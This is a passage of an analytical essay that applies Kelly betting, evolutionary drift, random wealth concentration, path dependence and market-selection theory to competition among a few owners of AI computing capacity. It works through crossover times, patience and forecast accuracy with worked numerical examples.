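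Samuelson also insisted that a Kelly investor can lose heavily over any horizon. Ziemba agrees and illustrates the point with 1,000 simulations of 700 bets in a row, each bet with a 14% edge. Full Kelly betting multiplied the starting wealth more than a hundredfold in 166 runs, compared with one run for bettors who staked half as much. But full Kelly betting ended at or below the starting wealth in 13% of runs, compared with about 5% for half stakes, and in its worst run $1,000 became $18.

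These are good reasons for Harriet to stay as she is, but she is still likely to lose share to Dick in the long run. Dick's typical wealth grows by 25% a round, Harriet's by 18% and Tom's not at all. Samuelson accepted that Dick's chance of finishing ahead of either of the others approaches certainty as the number of rounds grows. Competition among AI owners could therefore favour a particular attitude to risk, even if owners without it have no reason to adopt it. An owner that cares intensely about never losing what it has would tend to lose share to one that values each doubling equally.

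### Bet-hedging in plants and in owners

Biologists reached the same rule in a different way. In 1955 the geneticist Everett Dempster showed that when conditions vary from one generation to the next, the type with the highest geometric mean of offspring numbers wins, which means the type with the highest average log growth. John Gillespie developed the theory of variable fitness in the 1970s. In 1987 Jon Seger and Jane Brockmann reviewed bet-hedging strategies, which reduce the variation in a type's success but also lower its average.

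Suppose an annual plant triples in number in wet years and falls to a fifth in dry ones, and the two are equally common. Its average multiplier is 1.6, but a wet and a dry year together multiply it by 0.6, so it dies out. A variety that keeps half its seeds dormant each year, and loses none of them, doubles in wet years and falls to 0.6 in dry ones. Its average multiplier is only 1.3, but it grows by 20% over the two years. The dormant seeds serve the same purpose as the cash a Kelly bettor holds back. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) applies Kelly's model to living cells in the same way.

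Accidents that strike plants independently, as when one is eaten and its neighbour isn't, average out across a lineage of many organisms. This gives the lineage another protection, which a single owner largely lacks. Gillespie found that selection against this kind of variation weakens in proportion to population size. Only accidents that affect all the members at once, such as droughts, impose the full drag on growth.

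*Cooperation Evolution in Random Multiplicative Environments* (2008) considers players who gamble separately, then pool their wealth and split it equally within a group. If two players do this after every toss of the coin that gains 50% or loses 40%, their growth rate rises from −5.3% to −0.2% a round. With three players it is already positive, at about 1.6%, and in a very large group it approaches 4.9%.

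An owner can spread some risks by building ten data centres in ten countries. But a problem common to all ten, such as a bet on the wrong chip design or a hostile government at home, affects its whole fortune at once. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (2020) warns that maximising long-run growth can bring abrupt extinction in small populations whose growth varies a lot, and a single owner is a population of one.

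### The crossover time

Suppose that principals A and B start with equal capacity and that A's log growth rate is higher by d a year. Each also has yearly luck with standard deviation σ, independent of the other's luck and of earlier years. After T years, A's expected lead in log capacity is dT. The variance of that lead is 2σ²T, because each principal adds σ² every year, so its standard deviation is σ√(2T). The advantage therefore accumulates in proportion to time, whereas luck accumulates only with the square root of time. (For a single bettor, *Optimal Betting* (2025) similarly uses the law of large numbers to find the growth rate and the central limit theorem to measure the spread around it.) The two are equal when dT = σ√(2T), which gives the *crossover time*:

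T = 2σ²/d².

| Volatility (σ) | 1-point advantage | 5 points | 10 points | 20 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% a year | 200 years | 8 years | 2 years | 0.5 years |
| 20% a year | 800 years | 32 years | 8 years | 2 years |
| 30% a year | 1,800 years | 72 years | 18 years | 4.5 years |
| 50% a year | 5,000 years | 200 years | 50 years | 12.5 years |

At the crossover time, A has an 84% chance of being ahead. The chance is 69% after a quarter of that time and 98% after four times as long. The crossover time is inversely proportional to the square of d, so it depends heavily on how large the lasting differences between principals are. At a volatility of 30%, which is not unusual for the shares of a single large company, the crossover time is longer than any firm has existed for a 1-point advantage and less than five years for a 20-point advantage.

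A needs longer to overtake B if B has a head start. If B begins with four times A's capacity, A's 5-point advantage takes 28 years to bring the two level on average, and 121 years instead of 72 to give A an 84% chance of being ahead. Having more rivals also lowers A's chance of leading. If A has the same advantage over each of four equal rivals, its chance of leading all of them rises from 20% at the start to 63% at the crossover time.

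The longest times in the table are unrealistic because the contest would probably end first, and the principal with a small advantage could lose permanently. After 1,800 years, a 1-point advantage would give an expected lead of about 66 million to one, and luck could square that ratio or cancel the lead. Suppose instead that the contest ends when either principal holds 99% of their combined capacity and takes over the other. With a volatility of 30%, a principal with a 1-point advantage wins 62% of the time, after about 115 years on average. A 5-point advantage wins 93% of the time, after about 80 years, and a 20-point advantage wins almost always.

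The formula assumes that the advantage stays constant. If B copies A's strategy after ten years, A keeps the lead it has by then but gains no more. The formula also assumes that each year's luck is independent of earlier years. If bad years tend to follow good ones, accumulated luck grows more slowly and the crossover comes sooner. If good or bad years tend to come in long runs, the crossover comes later.

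Some advantages appear only in a crisis. Suppose a crisis comes once in 200 years on average and destroys 90% of a careless principal's capacity but none of a careful one's. Care then adds an average of about 1.2 percentage points of log growth a year, yet there is a 61% chance that no crisis comes in the first century. In that case, the careless principal would do just as well over the century, or better if care uses any resources. Studying a related question for genes, González Casanova, Spanò and Wilke Berenguer (2020) found in *The effective strength of selection in random environment* that rare bursts of strong selection eliminate the weaker type less effectively than constant weak selection of the same total intensity.

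### When principals share their luck

Luck that affects every principal alike slows drift, so it also shortens the crossover time. If the correlation between A's and B's yearly luck is ρ, the variance of their difference falls from 2σ² to 2σ²(1 − ρ), and the crossover time becomes

T = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/d².

With σ at 30% and an advantage of 5 points, a correlation of 0.5 shortens the wait from 72 years to 36, and a correlation of 0.9 shortens it to about 7.

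Thorp found the same effect in coin tossing. He compared a Kelly bettor with one who stakes half as much, on a coin that wins 51% of the time. When both bet on the same tosses, the Kelly bettor's expected lead equals one standard deviation of luck after 40,000 tosses. When they bet on separate tosses of identical coins, that takes five times as many tosses. Sharing the tosses cancels only part of the luck, because the two bettors stake different amounts.

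### How long a generation of owners lasts

Volatility also supplies the length of a generation, which the Herfindahl index leaves open.

Take n principals with equal shares of 1/n and no differences in strategy. In a given year, a principal's share changes by roughly 1/n times the gap between its own luck and the average luck of all n. That gap has a variance of σ²(1 − 1/n), so the change in share has a variance of σ²(1 − 1/n)/n². In the Wright–Fisher model, the standard model of a population that reproduces all at once, the share p of a type has a yearly variance of p(1 − p)/Ne if a generation lasts a year. Setting p = 1/n and equating the two variances gives

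Ne = n/σ².

Five principals with a volatility (σ) of 30% drift like a population of about 56 (5/0.09) that reproduces once a year. The five largest AI labs have an effective number of 4.5, which lowers the figure to about 50. Equivalently, the five principals drift like a population of five whose generations last 1/σ² years, which is about 11 years at a volatility of 30%, 100 years at 10% and 4 years at 50%.

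The threshold 1/Ne is then 1.8% a year for five principals. An advantage of 1 point a year is below this threshold and an advantage of 5 points is well above it, which fits the table of crossover times. By this measure, selection among a few owners is stronger than the 20% threshold in Moran's model suggested, because an advantage compounds for about 11 years in each generation.

The equivalence holds only while shares are roughly equal. In a finite population, a rare type can die out because its last few members have no offspring. A principal, by contrast, loses in proportion to its size, so a 30% loss in a bad year leaves it with 70%, however small it has become. If capital were infinitely divisible and nobody could be bought out or conquered, a principal with even the smallest lasting advantage would win in the end.

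### How long Kelly bettors take to pull ahead

A Kelly bettor is supposed to beat everyone else eventually, so gamblers and investment theorists have worked out similar waiting times to see how long that takes. Thorp compares two even-money games with edges of 1.0% and 1.1%. A player who stakes one unit per bet needs two million bets before the better game has an 84% chance of giving the better result. The crossover formula gives the same number, with σ close to 1 unit and d equal to 0.001. Thorp doesn't conclude that the choice of game is unimportant, since a player gives up nothing by picking the better one.

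A large edge can take even longer to outweigh luck if success is rare enough. Ziemba describes a scheme with an edge of 82.7% that involved buying lottery tickets with unpopular numbers. Almost all of the edge came from the tiny chance of a top prize, so the Kelly stake was only 65 one-dollar tickets for every $10 million of wealth. A bettor would have had to play for millions of years to have a high probability of a large gain.

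Better forecasts can outweigh luck much sooner. Suppose two bettors each divide all their wealth between the two outcomes of an event in proportion to the probabilities they believe in. Each outcome has a 50% chance. One bettor knows this, while the other believes the chances are 60% and 40%. The better forecaster then gains about 2% a round on the other, on average. If both bet on the same events at the same odds, the crossover comes after about 100 rounds.

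*Continuously Rebalanced Investment Strategies*, a 1991 article by the finance professor Mark Rubinstein, is a well-known critique of how long maximum-growth investing takes to show its advantage. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* reaches a more mixed conclusion, that the wait can be very long in risky situations, including many business ventures, but is moderate when risk is low. In *Survival of the Fittest on Wall Street*, Hens and Schenk-Hoppé (2004) respond to Rubinstein with simulations in which investors' own purchases move prices. Their most successful rule doubled its market share in eight periods and doubled it again after another 50. This suggests that better strategies can gain share faster when competitors affect one another's returns, as a few giant AI owners surely would.

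How many years a difference in growth rates takes to outweigh luck depends on how often a principal bets. Ziemba reports that the Medallion hedge fund makes thousands of trades that last a few seconds each, so it can make a very long run of bets quickly. A principal might make only a few decisions a decade about which chips to build or which government to support. Even if it also had thousands of AI systems trading at the fund's pace, with their separate luck mostly averaging out, those few large decisions would still determine most of its volatility.

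### When share matters more than wealth

The strategy that maximises an investor's wealth can differ from the one that maximises her share of total wealth. Lo, Orr and Zhang (2018), in *The Growth of Relative Wealth and the Kelly Criterion*, treat this share as the counterpart of a gene's frequency. They consider two investors who divide their money between a safe asset and a risky one, and ask how the first should invest to maximise her expected share, given what the second does. If he follows the Kelly criterion, so should she, and neither gains by deviating alone. If he deviates slightly from it, she should deviate in the same direction when she is the richer of the two and in the opposite direction when she is the poorer.

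In their example, the risky asset doubles or halves with equal chance, the safe one keeps its value, and the Kelly choice is to put half in each. If the rival puts 80% into the risky asset, then by their formula an investor with four fifths of all the wealth should put in about 61% over a single period, and one with a fifth only about 6%. If the poorer investor stays entirely in the safe asset, her share of the wealth rises from 20% to 29% when the gamble fails and falls to 12% when it succeeds, a slight gain on average.

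For AI owners, this would mean the leader copies some of its rivals' bets while the rivals try something different. Copying makes the leader's luck more correlated with theirs, which slows the drift that might cost it the lead. A smaller owner might back a chip design that everyone else has neglected, even if that bet's expected growth is a little lower. The model covers only two investors with fixed strategies, and the advice for longer horizons holds only when the rival is already close to the Kelly choice.

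Lo and colleagues find that, over an unlimited horizon, an investor's share approaches 100% if her log growth rate exceeds her rival's by any amount. They add that shares stay at their starting values if the growth rates are equal. That is true only if both investors also have identical luck, because independent luck would keep pushing their shares apart.

A deadline can change the best strategy. Browne's *Can You Do Better Than Kelly in the Short Run?* compares the Kelly criterion with the policy that maximises the chance of reaching a target, or of beating a rival, by a fixed date. In an extreme case from Thorp, a gambler has $1 and ten even-money bets to reach $1,024. The gambler can succeed only by staking everything on every bet, so a Kelly bettor has no chance. A principal that expects the division of AI capacity to become permanent within a few years might reason the same way, especially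 if it starts far behind.

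## How chance alone concentrates wealth and fixes early leads

The luck that can hide a better strategy for decades also makes equal owners' fortunes diverge, and it can leave one of them with nearly everything. So if very few owners end up holding the AI capacity, that is weak evidence that they had better strategies.

### Equal investors, unequal fortunes

Fargione, Lehman and Polasky (2011), in *Entrepreneurs, Chance, and the Deterministic Concentration of Wealth*, simulated 100,000 equally talented entrepreneurs who each start with one unit of capital. Every year, each earns a random return that is independent of earlier years and of everyone else's returns. They reinvest all of it and live on their wages, and their heirs do the same. Nobody has a lasting advantage, but the richest 1% still end up with nearly all the wealth, and any smaller fraction would too, given enough time.

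This happens because luck accumulates in log wealth, which after T years follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ√T. Once that spread is wide, people at the top of the curve have thousands of times the typical fortune. The share of the richest 1% is

Φ(σ√T − 2.33),

where Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| Volatility (σ) | Top 1% after 50 years | After 150 years | After 500 years |
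| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% a year | 5% | 14% | 46% |
| 20% a year | 18% | 55% | 98% |
| 30% a year | 42% | 91% | nearly 100% |

The average return does not appear in the formula, so wealth concentrates just as fast in a shrinking economy as in a booming one. In one of the simulations, the top 1% went from 40% of the wealth to 90% between years 50 and 150, which matches the last row. (Fargione and colleagues call the 0.3 in that simulation a variance, but their figures fit a standard deviation of 0.3.)

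*Instability and Concentration in the Distribution of Wealth* (Fernholz and Fernholz, 2014) models households that live forever, are equally patient and able, and choose how much to spend and how much risk to take. Each has its own risky investment, and they cannot insure one another. Simulations with a million households agree with the table. Fernholz and Fernholz also prove the stronger result that the richest household's share of wealth, averaged over time, tends to 100%.

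The richest household changes over time, however. The gap in log wealth between any two households is a random walk, which eventually returns to zero, so every leader loses first place in time. In a simulation with a volatility of 20%, one household held nearly all the wealth after a little over 1,000 years, but some 500 years later the richest household held less than a fifth.

If two AI owners start with equal capacity and have independent luck with an annual volatility of 30%, the chance that one of them holds more than 90% of their joint capacity is 25% after 20 years, 46% after 50 and 60% after 100. From a 90–10 split, the smaller owner has a 50% chance of catching up within about 59 years, which would give the larger one plenty of time to buy or conquer it first.

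It is harder to say how much of the concentration in real economies comes from this process. Fargione and colleagues found that their model fits the American wealth distribution of 1995 better than Pareto's law, the usual alternative. But Fernholz and Fernholz point to models with redistribution that produce Pareto's law and also come close to the American data, so a good fit does not settle the question. Vilks (2025) notes that economists have no agreed explanation for the rise in wealth concentration over the past half century. Lasting differences between people would also concentrate wealth. Robert Becker showed in 1980 that differences in patience alone can leave one household with all the capital.

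### What stops the process

Concentration stops when large fortunes grow proportionally more slowly than small ones. In *A Model of Economic Mobility and the Distribution of Wealth*, Fernholz (2016) finds that inequality depends only on how much individual investment risk households bear, which raises it, and how strongly their wealth reverts towards the average, which lowers it.

This rules out some apparent remedies. A tax that takes the same percentage of everyone's wealth leaves their shares unchanged. So does spending, unless the rich spend a larger fraction of what they have. Dividing estates among heirs does little if everyone does it. When Fargione and colleagues split each estate between two children every 80 years on average, wealth concentrated about as fast as before. According to Fernholz and Fernholz, the size of bequests doesn't matter in itself. There would be an equalising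 effect if the rich left 98% of their wealth to their children and the poor left 99%, but not if everyone left 1%.

In simulations by Fargione and colleagues, a tax on the largest inherited fortunes stopped wealth from concentrating further, even though it applied only to the top 0.1%. Concentration stopped at a higher level when returns were more volatile. Wages can also limit concentration, because a given salary adds proportionally more to a small fortune than to a large one. Fernholz and Fernholz find that this works only if parents do not care too much about leaving money to their children.

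These checks on concentration may be weaker for AI owners. Firms, states and self-renewing trusts do not die, so an inheritance tax might never apply to them, and wages would do less to equalise wealth if AI systems did most of the paid work. A government could still tax large holdings at higher rates or break them up.

### The Pólya urn

Shares never settle in the models so far, but they do in the Pólya urn, which the mathematicians Florian Eggenberger and George Pólya described in 1923.

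An urn holds one red and one blue marble. On each turn, a player draws a marble at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the urn then has two red marbles and one blue, so the chance of red on the next draw is two thirds. Each draw makes its colour more likely to be drawn again, but any two sequences with the same number of reds and blues are equally likely. Red, red, blue has a chance of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12, and red, blue, red has a chance of 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. Adding up the possible orders gives equal chances of zero, one, two or three reds in three draws. The same holds for any number of draws, so red's long-run share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%.

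The colour shares in each urn settle because later marbles change them less. The first draw moves red's share from a half to either a third or two thirds. After a thousand draws, one more moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Half of the variance in the final share arises by the time the number of marbles has doubled, and 90% by the time it has grown tenfold, whatever the starting number. The expected share never changes, as in the neutral Moran process, but in the urn no colour ever disappears.

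The result also depends on how many marbles the owners start with. If five owners start with one marble each, an owner's final share has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points around the expected 20%. If they start with 100 each, the standard deviation is less than two points.

Wienand, Lechner and colleagues (2015), in *Non-Selective Evolution of Growing Populations*, tested the urn model on two strains of a soil bacterium, in a medium where both grew equally fast. In each experiment, they put small random samples of cells into 120 wells and let them multiply for 11 hours. The average sample size ranged from about 3 to 20 cells across experiments. The final mixtures varied widely between wells, as in simulations of the urn. Wells ended up with a single strain about as often as expected from the random sampling alone, so growth itself had not eliminated either strain. With around ten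 founding cells, most of the variation arose during growth. With one or two founding cells, or several hundred, the final mixture depended almost entirely on the initial sample. Wienand and colleagues conclude that exponential growth stops drift, and that slow drift towards one strain resumes once births and deaths balance.

A founder effect can therefore become permanent in a growing population. Whether it would among AI owners depends on whether their luck averages out as they grow, as it does for marbles and bacteria. Luck does average out for a lab that wins customers one at a time. If its customer base tripled every year, half of the chance variation in its final share would occur in less than eight months. But a failed chip design or a confiscation affects a lab's whole capacity, however large it has become. In the model of Fargione and colleagues, which has this kind of luck, growth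 doesn't fix the shares. Large owners probably face mostly luck that affects their whole capacity, so their shares could keep drifting long after the luck in winning customers has averaged out.

### Increasing returns

In Pólya's urn, a colour with 60% of the marbles has a 60% chance of gaining the next one. *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure* (Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski, 1987) studies urns in which the chance depends on the share in other ways. If a 60% share brings a 70% chance, the leader tends to pull further ahead, but if it brings only a 55% chance, the shares tend to move back towards equality.

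The economist Brian Arthur had already given a concrete case in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. In his model, users arrive one by one in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. At first, everyone picks their favourite, so A's lead rises and falls at random. Once either technology is far enough ahead, even users who naturally prefer the other choose the leading one, and its lead can only grow.

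Puffert's *Path dependence* gives a numerical version. Each user gets a payoff of 10 from their favourite technology and 8 from the other, and every ten earlier adopters of a technology add 1 to its payoff. Once A leads by more than 20 adopters, everyone chooses A. It takes about 440 adopters on average for either technology to gain a lead of that size, and each has a 50% chance of winning. A better technology is more likely to win but can still lose. If A needed only about half as large a lead as B to win over users who prefer the other technology, it would win about two thirds of the time.

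The winner can also be worse for everyone. In another of Arthur's examples, A starts with a payoff of 10 and gains 1 with every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. Every user in turn picks A, although B's payoff after 40 adopters would have been 16, compared with 14 for A. A small subsidy for B cannot undo this, because A's payoff keeps rising while B's stays at 4. Arthur suggests that petrol cars may have beaten steam cars in this way, after one or two petrol designs gained a temporary edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, though he is cautious about the engineering claims.

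Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1995 that people can see such traps coming. A company that owned B, for example, could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. Puffert replies that people have poor foresight when a technology is new, and that even an efficient outcome leaves open which company gets the profits. The objection partly applies to AI, because Arthur assumed technologies that nobody owns, whereas AI labs own their models and can sell them at a loss to gain users. Being able to do so makes an inferior model less likely to win by accident, but it favours whoever starts with the most money.

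Arthur also found that two technologies can coexist if the benefits of adoption level off.

### Do early AI leads last?

An AI lab's revenue pays for computing power, which improves its models, which bring in more revenue. This loop keeps each lab's share constant on average if a lab with twice the capacity adds twice as much. It favours the leader only if the larger lab adds more than twice as much.

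Suppose each doubling of relative size adds 10 percentage points a year to a lab's log growth rate. A lab with twice its rival's capacity would then have about 19 times as much after ten years. If each doubling subtracted 10 points instead, its lead would shrink from 100% to 18%. In the first case, with a volatility of 30%, the larger lab would have an 81% chance of eventually dominating, compared with 67% based on its starting share alone. Half of the luck that decides the outcome would come in the first two and a half years.

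Moggi (2026), in *The AI Regime*, argues that the technology itself produces concentration. Performance improves fairly predictably with more computing power and data, which gives firms that invested early an advantage, and few others can afford the fixed costs. The rising share of the five largest chip owners is consistent with this argument. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a crash could strengthen dominant firms further by letting them absorb their rivals, as happened with railways, unless regulators act first.

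But these arguments better explain why there are few leaders than why any one of them would stay ahead. Leads in model quality have been short. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI first showed o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 on mathematics and coding tests. In February, xAI's Grok 3 took first place on LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced it in March. Meta had led in freely downloadable models but fell behind Chinese developers during the year.

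Labs' positions in computing power change more slowly, but they also shifted in 2026, when SpaceX rented a data centre to Anthropic. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about a third less capacity than OpenAI. If each lab's capacity kept growing as fast as its spending on compute, Anthropic would overtake OpenAI about 16 months later. So far, labs have stayed in the leading group longer than they have kept any particular place within it. A few years of data cannot show whether growth is more than proportional to size, especially while outside investors pay for much of the expansion.

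### When harsher selection rewards luck

*Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2026) shows that tougher competition can increase the role of chance, although one might expect it to let only the best survive.

In one model, each member of a large population has an inherited quality and a performance equal to that quality plus luck. Only the best performers reproduce. Their offspring inherit the quality with a small random change, but none of the luck. Reducing the number of parents speeds up improvement at first, but past a threshold, further reductions slow it down.

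When selection is very harsh, almost nobody is selected without extraordinary luck. The few individuals with the highest inherited quality mostly have ordinary luck, so they are not selected and their quality is lost. If more parents are selected, some of these individuals are among them. Talyigás and colleagues derive the best number of parents for very large populations. For a population of 10,000, their formula gives about 22 parents if luck varies twice as much as the inherited changes, 100 if it varies three times as much and 460 if it varies five times as much. These figures are rough, because simulations approach the formula very slowly as the population grows. When luck varies less than the inherited changes, the harshest selection works best.

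The theory does not carry over directly to five AI owners, but early elimination causes a similar problem among them. Suppose that owners' underlying growth rates differ with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and that yearly luck has a standard deviation of 30 points. The best of five owners would have an underlying growth rate about 5.8 points above average. If the top performer after one year took over all the others, its underlying advantage would average only about 1 point. If the takeover happened after 25 years instead, the top performer's advantage would average 3.7 points.

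The original model applies better to selection within a single principal that tests thousands of AI-designed strategies and keeps the top performers. If each test is short and noisy, the principal may improve faster by keeping the best few hundred strategies than by keeping only the best ten.

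## What markets select for when owners are few

Economists have long argued that competition can favour good strategies even when nobody knows in advance which ones are good. After the Second World War, critics of the standard theory of the firm objected that managers have neither the information nor the tools to maximise profits. Armen Alchian (1950), Stephen Enke (1951) and Milton Friedman (1953) replied that managers don't need them. Firms that happen to act like profit maximisers would expand, and the others would lose resources until they closed. In 1964 Paul Cootner applied the argument to stock markets, where traders who forecast better than average would get richer, so their forecasts would have more and more influence on prices.

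Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, call this the *market selection hypothesis* and survey the attempts to prove it. In their 1992 model, traders follow fixed rules for saving and investing. If all of them save at the same rate, a trader who combines the Kelly criterion with accurate forecasts ends up with all the wealth, and can drive out even rational traders who have a different attitude to risk. Alvaro Sandroni (2000) and Blume and Easley (2006) let traders choose how much to save as well as what to buy. In these later models, survival depends only on patience and the accuracy of beliefs, not on attitudes to risk, provided that total resources stay within fixed limits and traders can bet on every possible event.

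### The survival index

A simple case has two assets, one that pays $1 if a coin lands heads and one that pays $1 if it lands tails. Each trader spends a fixed fraction of its wealth every round and divides the rest between the two assets in proportion to the probabilities it believes in. The price of the heads asset equals the wealth-weighted average of the probabilities the traders give to heads. All traders pay the same price, so it cancels when we compare two traders. If both spend the same fraction and the coin lands heads, the ratio of their wealth is multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to heads.

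Take the two forecasters from the earlier comparison, one who knows that the coin is fair and one who believes it lands heads 60% of the time. The biased one gains 20% on its rival with every head (0.6/0.5 = 1.2) and loses 20% with every tail (0.4/0.5 = 0.8). One of each leaves it with 0.96 of its former relative wealth, which is the earlier loss of about 2% a toss (0.020 in the logarithm). This loss is the *relative entropy* between the truth and the trader's beliefs. If event s has a true probability of p_s and the trader believes it is q_s, the relative entropy is

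I = the sum over all events of p_s × ln(p_s/q_s),

which is zero for perfectly accurate beliefs and positive for any others.

Patience enters through the discount factor, β, the weight a trader gives to satisfaction in the next round relative to the present one. In the coin example, a trader with β = 0.95 spends 5% of its wealth each round. Blume and Easley combine the two in a survival index,

survival index = ln β − I.

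Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually loses its whole share. A biased trader can therefore make up for its errors by being more patient. If the accurate trader has a β of 0.95, the biased one needs a β of about 0.97 to match it, which means spending 3% of its wealth each round instead of 5%. When patience exactly offsets error, the ratio of their wealth becomes a random walk, and each trader holds nearly everything at some times and almost nothing at others.

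How much patience a trader needs to offset an error depends on how often traders bet. With one toss a year, a 2% edge in patience cancels the error. With one toss a month, the same error adds up to about 0.245 a year, and the biased trader would lose even if it never spent anything.

In this example, wealth shares change according to Bayes's rule, just as the probabilities of competing hypotheses do. But competition can select only among beliefs that somebody already holds. If the coin is fair but the closest anyone comes to believing so is a 60% chance of heads, the trader with that belief wins and heads stays overpriced forever. Five AI owners might hold only five views about which technologies will work, and all five could be wrong.

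When two traders' survival indices differ, an extra dollar becomes worth ever more to the loser relative to its worth to the winner. If total resources are limited, that can continue for ever only if the loser's consumption falls towards zero. The loser's attitude to risk affects how fast this happens, but not whether it does. Risk attitudes made more difference to Samuelson's Tom, Dick and Harriet because they faced odds that somebody else had set, whereas these traders set prices by betting against each other.

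### The most patient owner takes everything

If everyone's beliefs are equally accurate, markets select only for patience. Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that the most patient households would end up owning all the capital, and Robert Becker proved it in 1980. In Ramsey's model, households earn wages and a return, r, on any capital they own. A household with discount factor β adds to its capital as long as β(1 + r) is above 1, so one with a β of 0.97 keeps saving while the return is above about 3.1%. As capital accumulates, its return falls. Eventually only the most patient household still wants to hold any, and the rest have spent theirs and live on wages.

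Mitra and Sorger prove in *On Ramsey's conjecture* that when households cannot borrow, the most patient one owns everything after a finite time. Takashi Hayashi points out that if the return never fell, patient households' wealth would grow without limit while impatient households' wealth shrank towards zero or a subsistence level.

For an AI owner, impatience means using capacity for anything other than acquiring more of it. An owner that runs its AI systems to entertain its citizens or cure diseases is spending in this sense, however admirable the purpose. If two owners start with equal wealth and earn the same returns, but one spends 1% of its wealth a year and the other 5%, the first has about eight times as much after 50 years and about 60 times as much after a century. Ramsey's result does not show what the patient owner will eventually do with its capacity, and owners with very different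 goals might all reinvest at the same rate for now.

Reinvestment also protects against ruin. In 1999, Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner studied firms with uncertain earnings and found that those maximising the expected value of their dividends almost surely fail in finite time. They pay out cash above some reserve, and sooner or later a run of losses exhausts that reserve. Firms that keep more have a chance of surviving for ever, so after long enough nearly all the survivors would be firms that had not maximised profits, the opposite of what Friedman expected.

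Less patient owners can keep some capital if a government taxes income progressively or if newcomers keep arriving. Sorger (2002), in *On the long-run distribution of capital in the Ramsey model*, shows that under a progressive income tax, every household can own capital in the long run. The tax lowers the return on large fortunes, so the most patient household stops saving before it owns all the capital. Bouché and Pakhnin, in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, model an economy where people keep arriving with no capital. Either the most patient end up owning everything, as Ramsey thought, or others hold some capital too.

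### Fast growth favours owners who are hard to satisfy

Attitudes to wealth matter again once the economy grows without limit. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan 2008) models a growing economy in which some investors know the average growth rate and others are wrong about it. An investor's survival depends on beliefs, patience and relative risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. With γ = 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar, and with γ = 2 it cuts that value to a quarter.

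In a growing economy, Blume and Easley derive an index that amounts to

ln β − I − γg,

where g is the log growth rate of total resources. They warn against reading γ as a taste for safety here, because the term would be the same in a world without any risk. An owner with a high γ expects to be much richer later and to care much less about each dollar then, so it has a reason to spend now.

If the coin is flipped once a year and the economy grows by 2% a year, the trader who believes heads has a 60% chance can make up for its error with a γ about 1 lower than its rival's. At 20% growth, a difference of about 0.1 is enough. Yan finds that even slight differences in preferences can let an investor whose beliefs are persistently and substantially wrong dominate the market. If AI made the economy grow much faster, an even smaller difference could make up for the same error.

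Competition could select goals directly by favoring principals whose goals give them more reason to save. A principal that wants a comfortable life for a few thousand people gets little from its second trillion dollars, whereas one that wants to settle as many planets as possible may value it nearly as much as the first. If both are equally patient and forecast equally well, the second would save more and gain share. But this inference assumes that growth continues for a long time and that each principal has one stable scale of value, which a government or a quarrelling family may not have.

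### The limit is a long way off

These theorems describe what happens after an unlimited number of rounds. Yan finds that in models with realistic numbers, selection against wrong beliefs is "excessively slow". The table uses the coin example to show how slow it can be, comparing biased traders with an equally patient one who knows the coin is fair.

| Believed chance of heads | Average log loss per toss | Tosses until relative wealth halves, on average | Tosses until the average loss equals one standard deviation of luck |
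| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 0.0002 | 3,500 | 10,000 |
| 55% | 0.005 | 138 | 400 |
| 60% | 0.020 | 34 | 100 |
| 70% | 0.087 | 8 | 24 |

Halving an error cuts its cost to about a quarter, so competition removes large errors fairly quickly but hardly affects small ones. An owner that makes one big bet a year and overrates one side's chances by five percentage points would take over a century to lose half of its relative wealth. The last column shows the crossover time in bets.

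Learning slows selection further. A trader who has to estimate the coin's bias from the results still loses to one who knew it from the start, but the gap grows only with the square root of the number of tosses. Between the 100th toss and the 10,000th, it widens about tenfold. According to Blume and Easley, the same applies to two learners if one has more unknowns to estimate. Both learn the truth, but the slower learner still vanishes over an extremely long time.

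The number of traders also affects how long bad strategies last. Bradford DeLong and three colleagues argued in 1991 that overconfident traders could survive as a group, because a few would get so rich that the group's share of wealth rose even while the typical member's share fell. Blume and Easley show that this can happen only with infinitely many traders, and that with any finite number the group's share eventually goes to zero.

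If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and correct bets pay double, a trader who puts 90% of its money on heads and the rest on tails earns 16% per toss on average, while an accurate trader, who puts 60% on heads, earns 4%. But the reckless trader's typical wealth falls by about a quarter per toss. By a rough calculation, the combined wealth of a million reckless traders would keep up with their average return for about 50 tosses, but the combined wealth of five would keep up for only about six. A reckless strategy is unlikely to last long with few owners because its average return depends on rare lucky winners, and a small group probably won't include enough of them.

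A trader who loses nearly all their wealth can also keep influencing prices. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2003) models a 400-period market with an accurate trader and a pessimist. The economy grows by 12% a period, but the pessimist expects it to shrink by about 1%. After 100 periods the accurate trader almost certainly owns nearly everything, yet under a wide range of conditions the stock's volatility is about 90%, compared with 18% without the pessimist. This is because the pessimist buys claims that pay out only in a severe slump. These claims have a large effect on today's prices, and even a very small fortune can buy enough of them to matter.

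Evidence from ordinary firms also suggests that selection is weak over decades. *Theories of market selection* (Fontanelli, 2023) surveys studies that find wide and very long-lasting productivity gaps between competing firms. Most growth in overall productivity comes from firms improving, and only a residual part comes from good firms replacing bad ones.

### More kinds of owner can mean more luck

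In Moran's model, luck matters most when competitors are few. Massari (2019) finds nearly the reverse in *Market selection in large economies*. Luck can decide who survives in the long run if a market has a continuum of trader types, but not if the number of types is finite.

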